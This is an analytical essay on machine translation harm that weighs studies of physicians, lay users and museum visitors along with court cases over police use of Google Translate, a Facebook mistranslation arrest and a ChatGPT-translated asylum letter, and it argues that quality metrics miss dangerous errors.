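A mistranslated instruction does no damage until someone relies on it. A doctor may notice the error and call an interpreter, or a patient may find a sentence so odd that they ask about it. The harm a system does therefore depends on its users as well as its output. A rough estimate multiplies three things:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that the user misses it and relies on it × severity of the result

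Suppose two systems each translate 10,000 sentences of medical advice. System A's errors are mostly nonsense, like the "changes in poetry" that patients should expect after surgery, according to one Seattle translation. System B's errors are plausible, such as "four times a day" instead of "twice a day". For simplicity, assume that every error a user relies on does equal harm.

| | System A | System B |
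|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 400 | 100 |
| Share of errors that users notice | 95% | 30% |
| Errors that users rely on | 20 | 70 |

System A makes four times as many errors as System B, but users rely on far fewer of them. System B would still score much higher on a metric that averages error penalties.

Errors that people notice have a cost too, because someone has to phone an interpreter or the patient goes home without instructions. System A causes 380 such interruptions and System B causes 30. If relying on an error is k times as bad as an interruption, System A does less harm when:

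380 + 20k < 30 + 70k, which means k > 7

That assumption seems safe when the error is a wrong dose, but probably not for a chat with a hotel receptionist, so a tourist should choose System B.

Real systems make many kinds of error, so an evaluator should do the multiplication for each kind and add the results. Multiplying overall averages gives the wrong answer if severe errors are easier or harder to notice than mild ones. An evaluator can learn whether they are only by watching people use translations.

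### An experiment with 65 physicians

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested how well physicians can decide whether to give a patient a translation that the physicians can't read. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. They chose complex sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were much more common than in ordinary instructions. Three physicians who read Chinese judged 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They also rated the clinical risk of each translation on five levels, from insignificant to life-threatening, and rated nine as moderate or higher.

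The 65 participants were physicians who knew no Chinese. Almost half of them saw patients with limited English every day. The experiment had two rounds:

1. The physicians read each sentence with its Chinese translation, decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
2. They judged the same 28 sentences again, this time with one of two kinds of help.

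Thirty physicians got a quality estimate for each translated sentence, and the other 35 got a backtranslation from Google Translate. The estimates came from a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The team converted each score into one of three labels: the meaning is consistent with the source, the translation retains most of the meaning, or it preserves only some of the meaning and misses significant parts. They set the cut-offs using 125 sentences from simulated consultations whose translations a bilingual physician had checked.

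The team asked everyone to ignore legal requirements and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. The physicians were therefore deciding whether to also give the patient a written translation, which is less risky than replacing the interpreter with one.

The researchers wanted to measure appropriate reliance, which means using good translations, rejecting bad ones, and being confident only when one is right. They used confidence-weighted accuracy:

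score = average of (±confidence / 5) over the 28 sentences

The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one. A decision was correct if the physician handed over an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one. A wrong decision made with full confidence counts as −1, and a wrong decision made with the lowest confidence as only −0.2. The published averages appear to be multiplied by 100:

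| Group | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Backtranslation | 7.9 | 8.6 |

The improvement with quality estimation was statistically significant, unlike the tiny one with backtranslation. Both groups saw every sentence twice, so practice alone can't explain the difference. But even 19.6 is low on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect, fully confident decisions score 100.

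### Dangerous errors that quality estimation missed

The physicians with backtranslation did much better on the most dangerous translations. The table shows how many in each group correctly withheld six of the nine risky translations.

| Original sentence, shortened | Clinical risk | Withheld with backtranslation | Withheld with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take clonazepam for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
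| Take doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response can make people faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Don't drink or drive after taking Norco | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

On average, physicians with backtranslation would have given the risky translations printed in the paper to patients 13% of the time, compared with 54% for physicians with quality estimation. The paper prints only a sample of its sentences, so the figures for all nine risky translations may differ.

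The gap exists partly because COMET predicts general quality, not danger. Of the nine risky translations, two got the best label, five the middle one and two the worst. Both high-risk translations got the middle label, "retains most of the meaning", which may well have been true. But a physician who can't read Chinese can't tell whether the missing part is a polite phrase or the dose.

The physicians also seem to have read the labels too generously. If they had handed over only translations with the best label, they would have withheld seven of the nine risky ones and made the correct decision on 19 of the 28 sentences. Instead, 63% of them accepted the translation about the knee and 47% accepted the one about antibiotics, although the label implied that some of the meaning was missing. The strict rule would also have withheld five of the 15 adequate translations, which seems acceptable if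 an interpreter is available. The rule would need testing on other sentences, but this result suggests that changing the middle label to "ask an interpreter to check this" could make the same model much safer. In a survey afterwards, the physicians said that a plain verdict on whether the translation was correct was among the things they most wanted.

Confidence-weighted accuracy hides this problem because it counts all 28 sentences equally, so withholding a harmless translation lowers the score as much as handing over a life-threatening one. The physicians with quality estimation did better on the adequate translations, which outweighed their mistakes on the dangerous ones. A score weighted by severity would probably have favoured backtranslation.

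Backtranslation lets physicians use their own medical knowledge to judge a translation. Translated literally, the Chinese version of the epilepsy sentence gives the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and recommends a week of "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Physicians who see something like this in English can tell without a quality score that the translation shouldn't go to the patient.

However, backtranslation can make a good translation look bad. One text told a patient they were in hospital "because you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed", and it came back as "because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the odd present tense comes from the translation back into English. Backtranslation can also hide errors, as with the burrata that someone "entered". Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of help but didn't test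 this.

The physicians' own preferences would have been a poor guide to safety. Those with quality estimation rated their confidence in using the tool at work at an average of 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for those with backtranslation. Seeing Google Translate's errors may have made the second group wary of using machine translation at all, which would be reasonable given these 28 sentences.

The experiment covered one language pair, and both the translation system and the quality estimation model are now old. But automatic scores still don't always match clinical judgement. In June 2026, CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, described a study that found discrepancies between automatic metrics and human review of discharge instructions that language models had translated into Spanish.

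### Feedback for people who can't read the output

Physicians can at least recognise a dangerous instruction in English. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined that they wanted to share official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, they decided whether it was safe to share or whether a bilingual person should review it first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe. Nearly all the others contained an artificial critical error, such as a changed or missing detail.

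Participants made each decision once without help and once with one of four kinds of feedback:

- **Error highlights:** xCOMET marked suspected errors in the Spanish text.
- **Explanation:** the language model Llama 3 described the quality of the translation in a sentence or two.
- **Backtranslation:** Google Translate put the Spanish back into English.
- **Question table:** Llama 3 wrote questions about the English sentence, then answered them from the original and from the backtranslation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue.

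The percentages below come from the counts of decisions that Ki and colleagues publish. Each group had 18 people.

| Feedback | Safe translations shared, before and after | Unsafe translations held back, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 74%, 76% | 46%, 53% |
| Explanation | 73%, 69% | 53%, 68% |
| Backtranslation | 69%, 81% | 51%, 62% |
| Question table | 77%, 84% | 54%, 69% |

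Without feedback, people judged unsafe translations no better than chance. Even with the question table, they would have sent the neighbour almost a third of the unsafe translations.

The highlights helped least, probably because participants couldn't read the words that xCOMET had marked. One complained that it was pointless to learn that a word was wrong without learning what it meant. The explanations helped people hold back unsafe translations, but also made them hold back more safe ones. After reading an explanation, participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, compared with 7% for backtranslation and 8% for the question table. They still rated all three equally helpful. The explanations came from Llama 3, which dates from 2024, and a current model would probably give better ones.

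The experiment gives little reason to prefer the question table to backtranslation, although Ki and colleagues conclude that the table works best. The people who got the table had the highest final accuracy, 76.5% compared with 71.6% for backtranslation, but they had already been more accurate without help. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the backtranslation group. Neither method reveals an error that Google Translate happens to correct when translating back into English.

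Backtranslation improved decisions overall in Ki and colleagues' experiment but not in the one with physicians, perhaps because of the choice of texts. Ki and colleagues inserted errors into good Spanish translations, so a safe sentence probably came back nearly unchanged and a changed detail stood out. The physicians had to find real errors among many harmless oddities. Their task was closer to everyday use, so people who rely on backtranslation at home may do worse than Ki and colleagues' participants.

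An app could remove the decision by hiding translations that are probably wrong. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites research suggesting that users dislike this and prefer warnings with guidance. The paper also points out that people then need to know how to recover from the error. A hospital can give its staff an interpreter's phone number, but someone writing to a neighbour may have nobody to ask.

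### Fluent errors and trust

The evidence that readers lose more trust over clumsy wording than over wrong meaning goes back to a pilot survey in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018). The survey mixed good translations with some that were clumsy and others that read well but were wrong. It didn't control for whether an error would lead to a wrong decision, so it couldn't show how people react when an error has consequences for them.

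Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, added consequences in an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages with an English translation, chose which of two pictures matched each one, and then learned whether they were right. The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained errors of one kind, which depended on the group:

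| Errors | Example | Willingness to use the tool again, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but harmless | "Bristle instrument" for a string instrument | 2.81 |
| Inaccurate but harmless | | 3.00 |
| Misleading | "Write letters" for "I stepped on letters" | 2.90 |

The misleading example made a wall of sticky notes look like the right answer, when the woman had been standing on a floor decorated with letters. Yet people who saw such errors were no less willing to use the tool again than people who saw harmless clumsiness. Both groups were significantly less willing than the group that saw harmless inaccuracies. However, the differences are very small and no larger than the standard errors of about 0.2, so the exact order shouldn't carry much weight.

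The museum also told people when they had chosen the wrong picture. Outside an experiment, someone who acts on a misleading translation may never discover the error, in which case it can't reduce their trust. The 2018 result may therefore be closer to everyday life, even though the newer experiment is more realistic in other ways.

Visitors who were highly proficient in Spanish noticed all three kinds of error, while those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy wording. Visitors with no Spanish didn't reliably notice any, although native English speakers had spotted the clumsy wording when the team tested the materials. Misleading errors led both less proficient groups to choose the wrong picture more often, but didn't make them less confident. People who had seen misleading errors were more likely to say they compared the Spanish with the English, but this didn't help those who knew too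 little Spanish to compare them properly.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people rely on bad translations mainly because they don't know how to check them, rather than because they believe them. If so, warning people that MT makes mistakes won't help much unless they also get a way to check. Marine Carpuat co-wrote this experiment, the 2018 survey and both studies on feedback, so it would be useful for other research groups to repeat them.

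Current language models rarely write anything as clumsy as "bristle instrument". This is mostly an improvement, because readers no longer reject correct translations for their style, but it also removes a warning sign of errors. Suppose better style raises the share of errors that users rely on from 30% to 90%, and the errors are as severe as before. The new system then does less harm only if it makes fewer than a third as many errors.

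The best models may well meet that condition for Spanish discharge instructions. They are much less likely to meet it for Dinka, where a doctor could read an invented medical conversation in ordinary English and have no reason to doubt it.

People sometimes rely on a translation without knowing it. Carpuat and colleagues point out that language models can translate as one step in a larger task. A doctor who asks for a summary of a patient's foreign-language medical records, for example, may never see the translated text. Neither backtranslation nor a quality label would help unless the software also showed that it had translated something.

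### The trial at St James's Hospital in Dublin

The newest test in a hospital involves conversation rather than written instructions. In *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column of 3 December, Emerson (2026) presents AI translation at St James's Hospital as good news and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

St James's, Ireland's largest acute hospital, hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, or about 26 times a day, according to Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*. Most assignments were in person but took less than an hour. Ukrainian was the most common language, followed by Russian and Romanian. In July 2026, the hospital was looking for a tool that staff could use immediately in urgent situations, and in short appointments where patients answer quick questions about their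 medical history. The tool had to be easy to use, translate well in a medical context and comply with EU data protection law.

These were conditions for buying the tool, and no results from the trial appear to have been published so far. Without an error rate, a count of misunderstandings or a comparison with interpreters, the column is evidence that the tool made a favourable impression, but not that it is safe.

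Emerson's argument is also only partly convincing. An emergency department is demanding, but errors are easier to notice there because staff and patients can repeat a question, point to where it hurts and see when the other person looks puzzled. A patient reading a letter at home can do none of these things, so success at St James's would be better evidence about other short conversations than about written instructions.

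Like a small test set, a short trial could easily miss rare errors. If a dangerous misunderstanding occurred in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, there would be a 46% chance of none occurring in a month, even if the tool took over all 26 conversations a day. Staff couldn't report a misunderstanding that nobody noticed, so interpreters would have to check recordings of the conversations to find it. The hospital could also count how often staff gave up on the tool and called an interpreter.

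## Police and courts relying on online translators

Many police cars carry cameras, so when an officer talks to a driver through an online translator, interpreters can often review the recording later. American courts have relied on such recordings in disputes over car searches. An officer without a warrant may search a car if the driver consents, but the prosecution must then prove that the consent was genuine. A judge therefore decides whether the translated request served its specific purpose of obtaining genuine consent.

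### A request to search a car in Kansas

At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, whose car had a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his laptop and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was going to see an uncle in Kansas City and was driving his girlfriend's car. He later asked to search the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

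In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2018) had to decide whether the driver had agreed to a search of his car. The officer, Wolting, testified that he had typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and had pointed two fingers at his eyes and then at the car. Google Translate's Spanish for "Can I search the car" was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" But *buscar* means to look for something, not to look through it. Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car".

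Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording, said a Spanish speaker wouldn't ask to search a car in quite this way, so Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess the question. Sara Gardner said the sentence was literally correct but wasn't the question Wolting meant to ask. She counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he didn't understand. Once, probably when asked about his driver's licence, he answered, "Do you have a driver for the license?"

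Consent to a search is valid only if it is "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given" and the police used no duress or coercion. Judges consider all the circumstances, including how the person behaved. In an earlier Kansas case, an expert testified that a Mandarin-speaking woman couldn't understand simple questions in English. The judge gave more weight to the woman's conduct and to a recorded call from jail, in which she said she had let the police look in the back of her car.

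Cruz-Zamora's behaviour was harder to interpret. According to Wolting, he said "yeah, yeah go" and told Wolting not to steal his money, which suggests he understood that Wolting wanted to search the car, not find it. He also stood by the road during the search without protesting. But on the recording, he says he doesn't understand, Wolting types something, and he replies, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody had saved what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. The judge, Carlos Murguia, couldn't tell what Cruz-Zamora was agreeing to, or whether he had taken the question for an order. Murguia ruled the consent invalid because the government hadn't proved that Cruz-Zamora understood, though he didn't find that Cruz-Zamora had misunderstood.

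The missing record may have mattered as much as the wrong verb. The interpreters were judging a sentence reproduced from Wolting's memory of what he typed, and Google Translate may have shown something else that night. Even a flawless translation would have been hard to defend without a saved copy. A police force choosing a translation tool should therefore check whether the tool keeps a log, which a quality score doesn't cover.

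The government also argued that Wolting had relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's work either. The second point is strong, because physicians who knew no Chinese often accepted dangerous translations. But the good-faith exception ordinarily covers mistakes made by someone other than the officer, and Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. Murguia refused to apply the exception and barred the prosecution from using the drugs as evidence.

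Murguia added that it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a driver's name or destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search. So the same tool could be good enough for one question in a conversation and not for the next. An officer can't undo a search, but can ask about a destination again if the answer is strange.

A year earlier, a federal judge in Texas had accepted a search after an officer, also using Google Translate, asked "Puedo buscar?" In that case, *Salas Antuna*, the officer had first asked in English and pointed to his eyes and the trunk, and the driver had opened it. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, compares the two cases and points out that police can't expect to call in interpreters on demand. That is a fair defence of officers on a remote road at night, but it didn't help Wolting, who had a live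 interpreter available but didn't know it.

### Scoring the same question

A metric that counts shared words would have liked the Spanish sentence. Suppose the reference translation is "¿Puedo registrar el auto?", with the usual verb for a police search. The table compares Google's version with a polite alternative that any driver would understand, counting each punctuation mark as a word:

| Translation | Meaning | Words shared with the reference | Word pairs shared |
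|---|---|---|---|
| ¿Puedo buscar el auto? | Can I look for the car? | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| ¿Me permite revisar su coche? | Will you let me check your car? | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 |

Human raters would probably disagree about how serious the error is. A strict rater might mark *buscar* as a major error, with an MQM penalty of 5. A lenient one might reason, like Gardner, that the verb is literally correct, add that the driver could guess the rest, and mark it as a minor error with a penalty of 1.

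Even the strict rating would barely affect an average score. If Wolting had asked 40 questions and the other 39 translations had been perfect, the average penalty would be only 0.125. But the court cared about whether the driver had understood one particular question.

### The Spanish form in the patrol car

A Pennsylvania court rejected a search even though the problem may not have been a mistranslation. State trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 in December 2018, and they passed Hoy's phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. The app started translating whenever one of them paused. It left many of Carmenates' answers untranslated and turned some of the longer ones into nonsense, such as "the suitcase with the coat over coat". Hoy still testified that he had no trouble understanding the answers.

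Hoy then asked through the app whether he could "see" the luggage, and Carmenates said yes. Carmenates took a suitcase out of the car, but Hoy pointed to a black duffel bag instead and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and Hoy found about 39 pounds in all. Carmenates testified that he had thought Hoy only wanted to see the luggage, and that he hadn't known he could refuse.

In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, Judge Dubow (2021), writing for the state's Superior Court, upheld the suppression of the evidence. She criticised Trooper Hoy for saying "see" when he could have said "search", "examine" or "look inside". An accurate Spanish translation of "see" would have been just as ambiguous, yet it would have received full marks under a method that compares the output with the source. Hoy's English was unfit for the purpose before it was translated,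 as was the doctor's "Hold the kidney medicine".

Dubow also considered it critical that Hoy had a Spanish consent form in his car and never offered it. This seems to me the most useful detail in either case for anyone who buys translation software. A request for consent is the most consequential thing an officer says during a stop, and one of the most predictable. A police force can have it translated and checked once, then use it for years, and the signed form also serves as a record. Machine translation is more useful for what nobody can prepare, such as the driver's answers. A form won't help a driver who can't read or who speaks a language the force didn't plan for, but Spanish speakers aren't unusual in Pennsylvania.

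Other circumstances also weakened the consent. Carmenates stood in the cold without a jacket while Hoy sat in the heated car, and Hoy still had Carmenates's licence. In 2020, a panel of the same court ruled that the consent was valid, but the court later withdrew that decision and reheard the case. Courts, like annotators, can disagree about whether the translation of the same conversation was good enough.

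Whether a court admits the evidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the translation was adequate. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* describes an October 2021 federal ruling in Pennsylvania about a stop in which police found fentanyl. The judge cited the Kansas decision and agreed that Google Translate hadn't been enough, but still refused to suppress the evidence.

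### An arrest over a "good morning" post

Unlike Cruz-Zamora and Carmenates, some people don't know that a machine is translating their words. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer on Facebook, with the greeting "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). Israeli police arrested him without having an Arabic-speaking officer read the post.

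The man hadn't asked for a translation and wasn't going to read one, which makes him what Carpuat and colleagues call an indirect stakeholder. A survey of satisfied Facebook users wouldn't have included him in that role, and he had no chance to correct the error before the police acted on it. The photo made the wrong meaning more believable. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, reports that the police connected the false translation with the bulldozer in the photo because attackers had used such vehicles before. In other settings, a picture can help readers spot a mistranslation.

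Facebook offers automatic translations so that people can get the gist of a post. A friend who saw "attack them" under a cheerful photo would probably have laughed or asked what it meant. The police used the same translation as grounds for an arrest, which was serious enough to justify the small effort of phoning an Arabic speaker first.

Police who search for threats face the same false-alarm problem as programs that search for critical errors. If real threats are as rare as harmless posts that the software mistranslates as threats, about half of the posts that look threatening in translation are harmless. It isn't clear that officers found this post by searching, since press reports say only that someone notified them.

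The main facts are well established, but some of the details come only from Haaretz. A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had detained a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement over his Facebook page and released him when the suspicion proved false. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) states that police would neither confirm nor deny the rest, but The Independent, citing Haaretz, wrote that the district police had confirmed the details. The spokeswoman said the man was released immediately, while Haaretz reported that he was released after a few hours.

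Facebook admitted the mistranslation. In Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*, an engineering manager at the company apologises to the man and his family and says it has taken steps to address the issue. He doesn't explain the cause, and press accounts of it conflict. Magid writes that the colloquial greeting differs from "hurt them" by one letter, but Arab News saw no apparent similarity between the phrases. The cause of the software's error therefore remains unclear, although the incident shows quite well how the police went wrong.

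### A witness letter translated with ChatGPT

A translation can cause trouble in court even if no one identifies an error in it. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's commentary that quotes the decision, describes an asylum appeal before the UK's First-tier Tribunal. A witness known as YR had written a letter saying he had been politically active with the appellant in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. YR told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it into English.

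The judge then noticed that the letter ended with what looked like a chatbot's offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", add notarisation language or make the wording more neutral. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and asked his daughter to check that the meaning was the same. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had to notice this, and that YR hadn't provided a witness statement with a signed declaration that it was true.

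The Home Office's representative objected that YR's evidence went beyond what the appellant himself had said about his activities. The judge recorded that the Home Office did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of ChatGPT, given that a human had been involved. The case therefore doesn't settle how much weight an AI translation deserves when the other side objects to its use, and First-tier Tribunal decisions don't bind other judges.

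The Home Office's objection still shows what a translation of evidence has to get right. If the Arabic had described the appellant as a "known" member and the English as a "distinguished" one, an annotator might have marked a minor error or none, but in an asylum case the change could make the witness appear to exaggerate. There is no sign that this happened here. But the leftover sentence offered to change the wording, which is worrying when the text is testimony rather than a cover letter. The daughter's check was sensible, though American hospitals would need a qualified translator to review a text this important.

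The stray sentence also raised doubts about who had written the letter. Such doubts matter more now that the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, is worried about fabricated evidence. That month it warned that AI's ability to generate documents could threaten the integrity of the whole appeal system (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). People who use AI only to translate genuine evidence may come under the same suspicion. They would be wise to file the original, name the tool and say who checked the translation.

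A bad translation can also affect how other documents are treated. In another immigration case before the Upper Tribunal, the appellant complained that a judge had given no weight to any of the supporting documents because of limited translation errors in some of them. If so, the errors did far more harm than a quality score for the faulty sentences would indicate.

### How often such failures happen

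An incident proves that a failure is possible and can show each step that led to it. The Kansas recording revealed that the driver was confused, that the trooper went ahead anyway and that nobody had kept the translation. A benchmark can't provide this, because it stops at the output. But incidents can't show how often a failure happens, since that requires a second number:

failure rate = uses that failed / all uses

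Nobody appears to know how many conversations police conduct through Google Translate or how many of them fail. Drivers ask a court to suppress evidence only if the police found some. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing illegal in the car would normally drive away, and no judge would hear about the misunderstanding. Conversations that went well are missing from court records too, so it isn't clear whether translation fails more or less often than the cases suggest.

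Press coverage is no better as a measure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists 26 reports on a single event, the "good morning" arrest. When the software instead makes a real threat look harmless, no arrest follows and the error may never be noticed.

Some of these incidents are also becoming dated faster than others. A current language model told that a police officer is speaking would probably use a better verb than *buscar*, but it would not help when an officer asks to "see" a bag or keeps no record of the question.

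A police force could measure the failure rate by having interpreters check the consent requests in a random sample of recorded stops, including stops where officers found nothing. If the interpreters found no misunderstanding in 300 requests, the force could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. The force would need the saved text of every translation, and no translations were saved on Wolting's laptop.

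## Scoring a translation by success at a later task

In the Kansas case, nobody could show that the driver had understood one particular question. Researchers can test translations in a similar way through task-based evaluation, in which they give a translation to a person or program with a task to do and measure how well the task goes. This shows what the translation is useful for and whether a general quality score could have predicted that usefulness.

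### Tasks that tolerate bad translations

In the late 1990s, a US government project tried to find out how bad a translation can be before it becomes useless for a particular job. Doyon, White and Taylor (1999), in *Task-Based Evaluation for Machine Translation*, describe how 17 government analysts worked with English translations of Japanese news articles, most of them by machines. The team expected filtering to tolerate the most errors and gisting the fewest. White, Doyon and Talbott (2000), in *Task Tolerance of MT Output in Integrated Text Processes*, report how many of the translations were good enough for each task:

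| Task | What the analysts did | Good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sorted texts into crime, economics, politics or none of these | 67% |
| Filtering | Decided whether a text fitted any of the three topics | 53% |
| Extraction | Marked names, places, dates and sums of money | 50% |
| Triage | Ranked texts by relevance to a problem | 47% |
| Gisting | Rated how much of the key information had survived | 29% |

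Detection came out as the most tolerant task, perhaps because a few keywords are often enough to recognise a topic.

The percentages are less informative than they look because, for every task except triage, the pass mark was the average result across all the translations. Roughly half will usually pass such a test, however hard the task is. In the gisting task, one human translation did so well that it raised the average, and only one of the six machine translations passed. A fixed requirement, such as finding 90% of the names, would have told the analysts more. But the project's basic idea is sound, since a translation can be too poor for listing the people in an article and still be good enough for filing it under "crime".

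### Translations that break a program

Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, replaced the analysts with programs and used them to test metrics. The programs could process only English, so questions in other languages had to be machine-translated first. In one example, MT turned a Chinese question about whether Cambridge has any Jamaican food into "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", which would make a search program look for restaurants in Jamaica.

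The team used three tasks:

| Task | What the program does | Languages translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Flight queries | Turns a question about flights into a database query | Chinese, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish |
| Question answering | Finds the answer to a question in a paragraph | Arabic, Chinese, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| Dialogue | Keeps track of what a customer has asked for | Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian |

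Professional translators had already produced versions of the same questions in all these languages, so the researchers knew the right answers. They tested each metric as follows:

1. Run the program on the original English and keep only the items it gets right.
2. Translate the foreign versions of these items into English by machine and run the program again.
3. If the program now fails, blame the translation.
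4. Have the metric score the translation, and use a cut-off chosen on separate data to turn the score into "good" or "bad".
5. Compare these verdicts with the program's successes and failures.

For the comparison they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which guessing scores 0. They tested nine metrics, including these:

| Metric | Flight queries | Question answering | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
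| BLEU | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| chrF | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| COMET | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
| UniTE | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET without a reference | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Majority vote of the best three | 0.251 | 0.168 | 0.248 |

Values below 0.3 are negligible by a common convention. If half of the translations had broken the task, a value of 0.25 would mean the metric was right about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. Combining the metrics by vote hardly helped, which suggests that they make similar mistakes.

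For Chinese flight queries, the best COMET cut-off between good and bad translations was −0.028. A correct translation, "Sunday afternoon from Miami to Cleveland", scored −0.1 and so counted as bad. Another scored 0.51 although it dropped the customer's request to fly with United Airlines. The best COMET cut-off also varied by use, averaging 0.21 across languages for flight queries and 0.58 for dialogue, so a company couldn't assume that a safe score for one use would be safe for another.

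### How far the programs are to blame

These results would underrate the metrics if the programs had often failed on good translations. Keeping only the items that a program got right in English removes questions that were too hard for it, but not all of its weaknesses. The flight program handled "nonstop flights" but failed when a correct translation said "direct", so a metric that rated this translation as good was penalized.

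To see how often this happened, Moghe and colleagues took one language for each task and examined 100 cases where COMET's rating didn't match the program's result. The program caused the mismatch in 25% of the cases for flight queries, 20% for question answering and 5% for dialogue.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of the translations broke the task and that COMET erred equally often in both directions. Then:

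correlation = 1 − 2 × share of wrong verdicts

COMET's correlation of 0.228 for flight queries means that 38.6% of its verdicts were wrong. Leaving out a quarter of these wrong verdicts raises the correlation to about 0.36. The same correction gives about 0.24 for question answering and 0.27 for dialogue. The programs' weaknesses therefore explain part of the poor result for flight queries, but almost none of the poor result for dialogue.

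In many of the remaining mistakes, COMET rejected a translation that had worked. In the Russian dialogues, 73% of these translations contained no error, and another 26% had only left something out, often a pleasantry that the program didn't need. COMET also tended to miss wrong names. A metric treats "Lester" instead of "Leicester" as a small typo, but it gives a booking program the wrong place.

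The programs are now several years old. A current language model would understand "direct", and might guess that someone in Cambridge who asks for "a good meal in Jamaica" wants Jamaican food. The errors that make a task fail today are probably fewer and different, so the exact correlations are out of date.

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, avoided the problem by having people do the task. Four language models translated 360 very short English stories, each about one person, and native speakers counted the people in each translation. The metric was a reference-free version of COMET.

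| System | COMET, Russian | Correct counts, Russian | COMET, Romanian | Correct counts, Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.7 | 80.6% | 85.6 | 77.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 83.4 | 80.6% | 85.0 | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.2 | 88.6% | 85.4 | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5 | 84.7% | 80.4 | 79.4% |

EuroLLM had the highest COMET score in both languages, yet readers counted correctly more often with Llama, which had the lowest. In Arabic, Llama came last on both measures, so the metric wasn't always misleading. Most wrong counts happened because a translation changed the gender of a pronoun or job title halfway through, which made one architect look like two people. Some of these counts are debatable, because a masculine job title can properly refer to a woman in some languages. But the number of people can matter a great deal. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications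 that failed after MT turned "I" into "we", which made them appear to cover several people.

### Why a good ranking doesn't identify the bad sentence

None of this contradicts the good results that metrics get when they rank whole systems. Suppose system A is 2 points better than system B on every sentence, on a scale of 100, and a metric typically misjudges a single translation by 15 points in a random direction. On one sentence, the metric will prefer A only 54% of the time. Over 2,000 sentences, its typical error shrinks to:

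error in the difference = √2 × 15 / √2,000 ≈ 0.5 points

The metric will then almost always rank A first. This helps someone buying a translation system, but not the passenger whose request for United Airlines disappeared.

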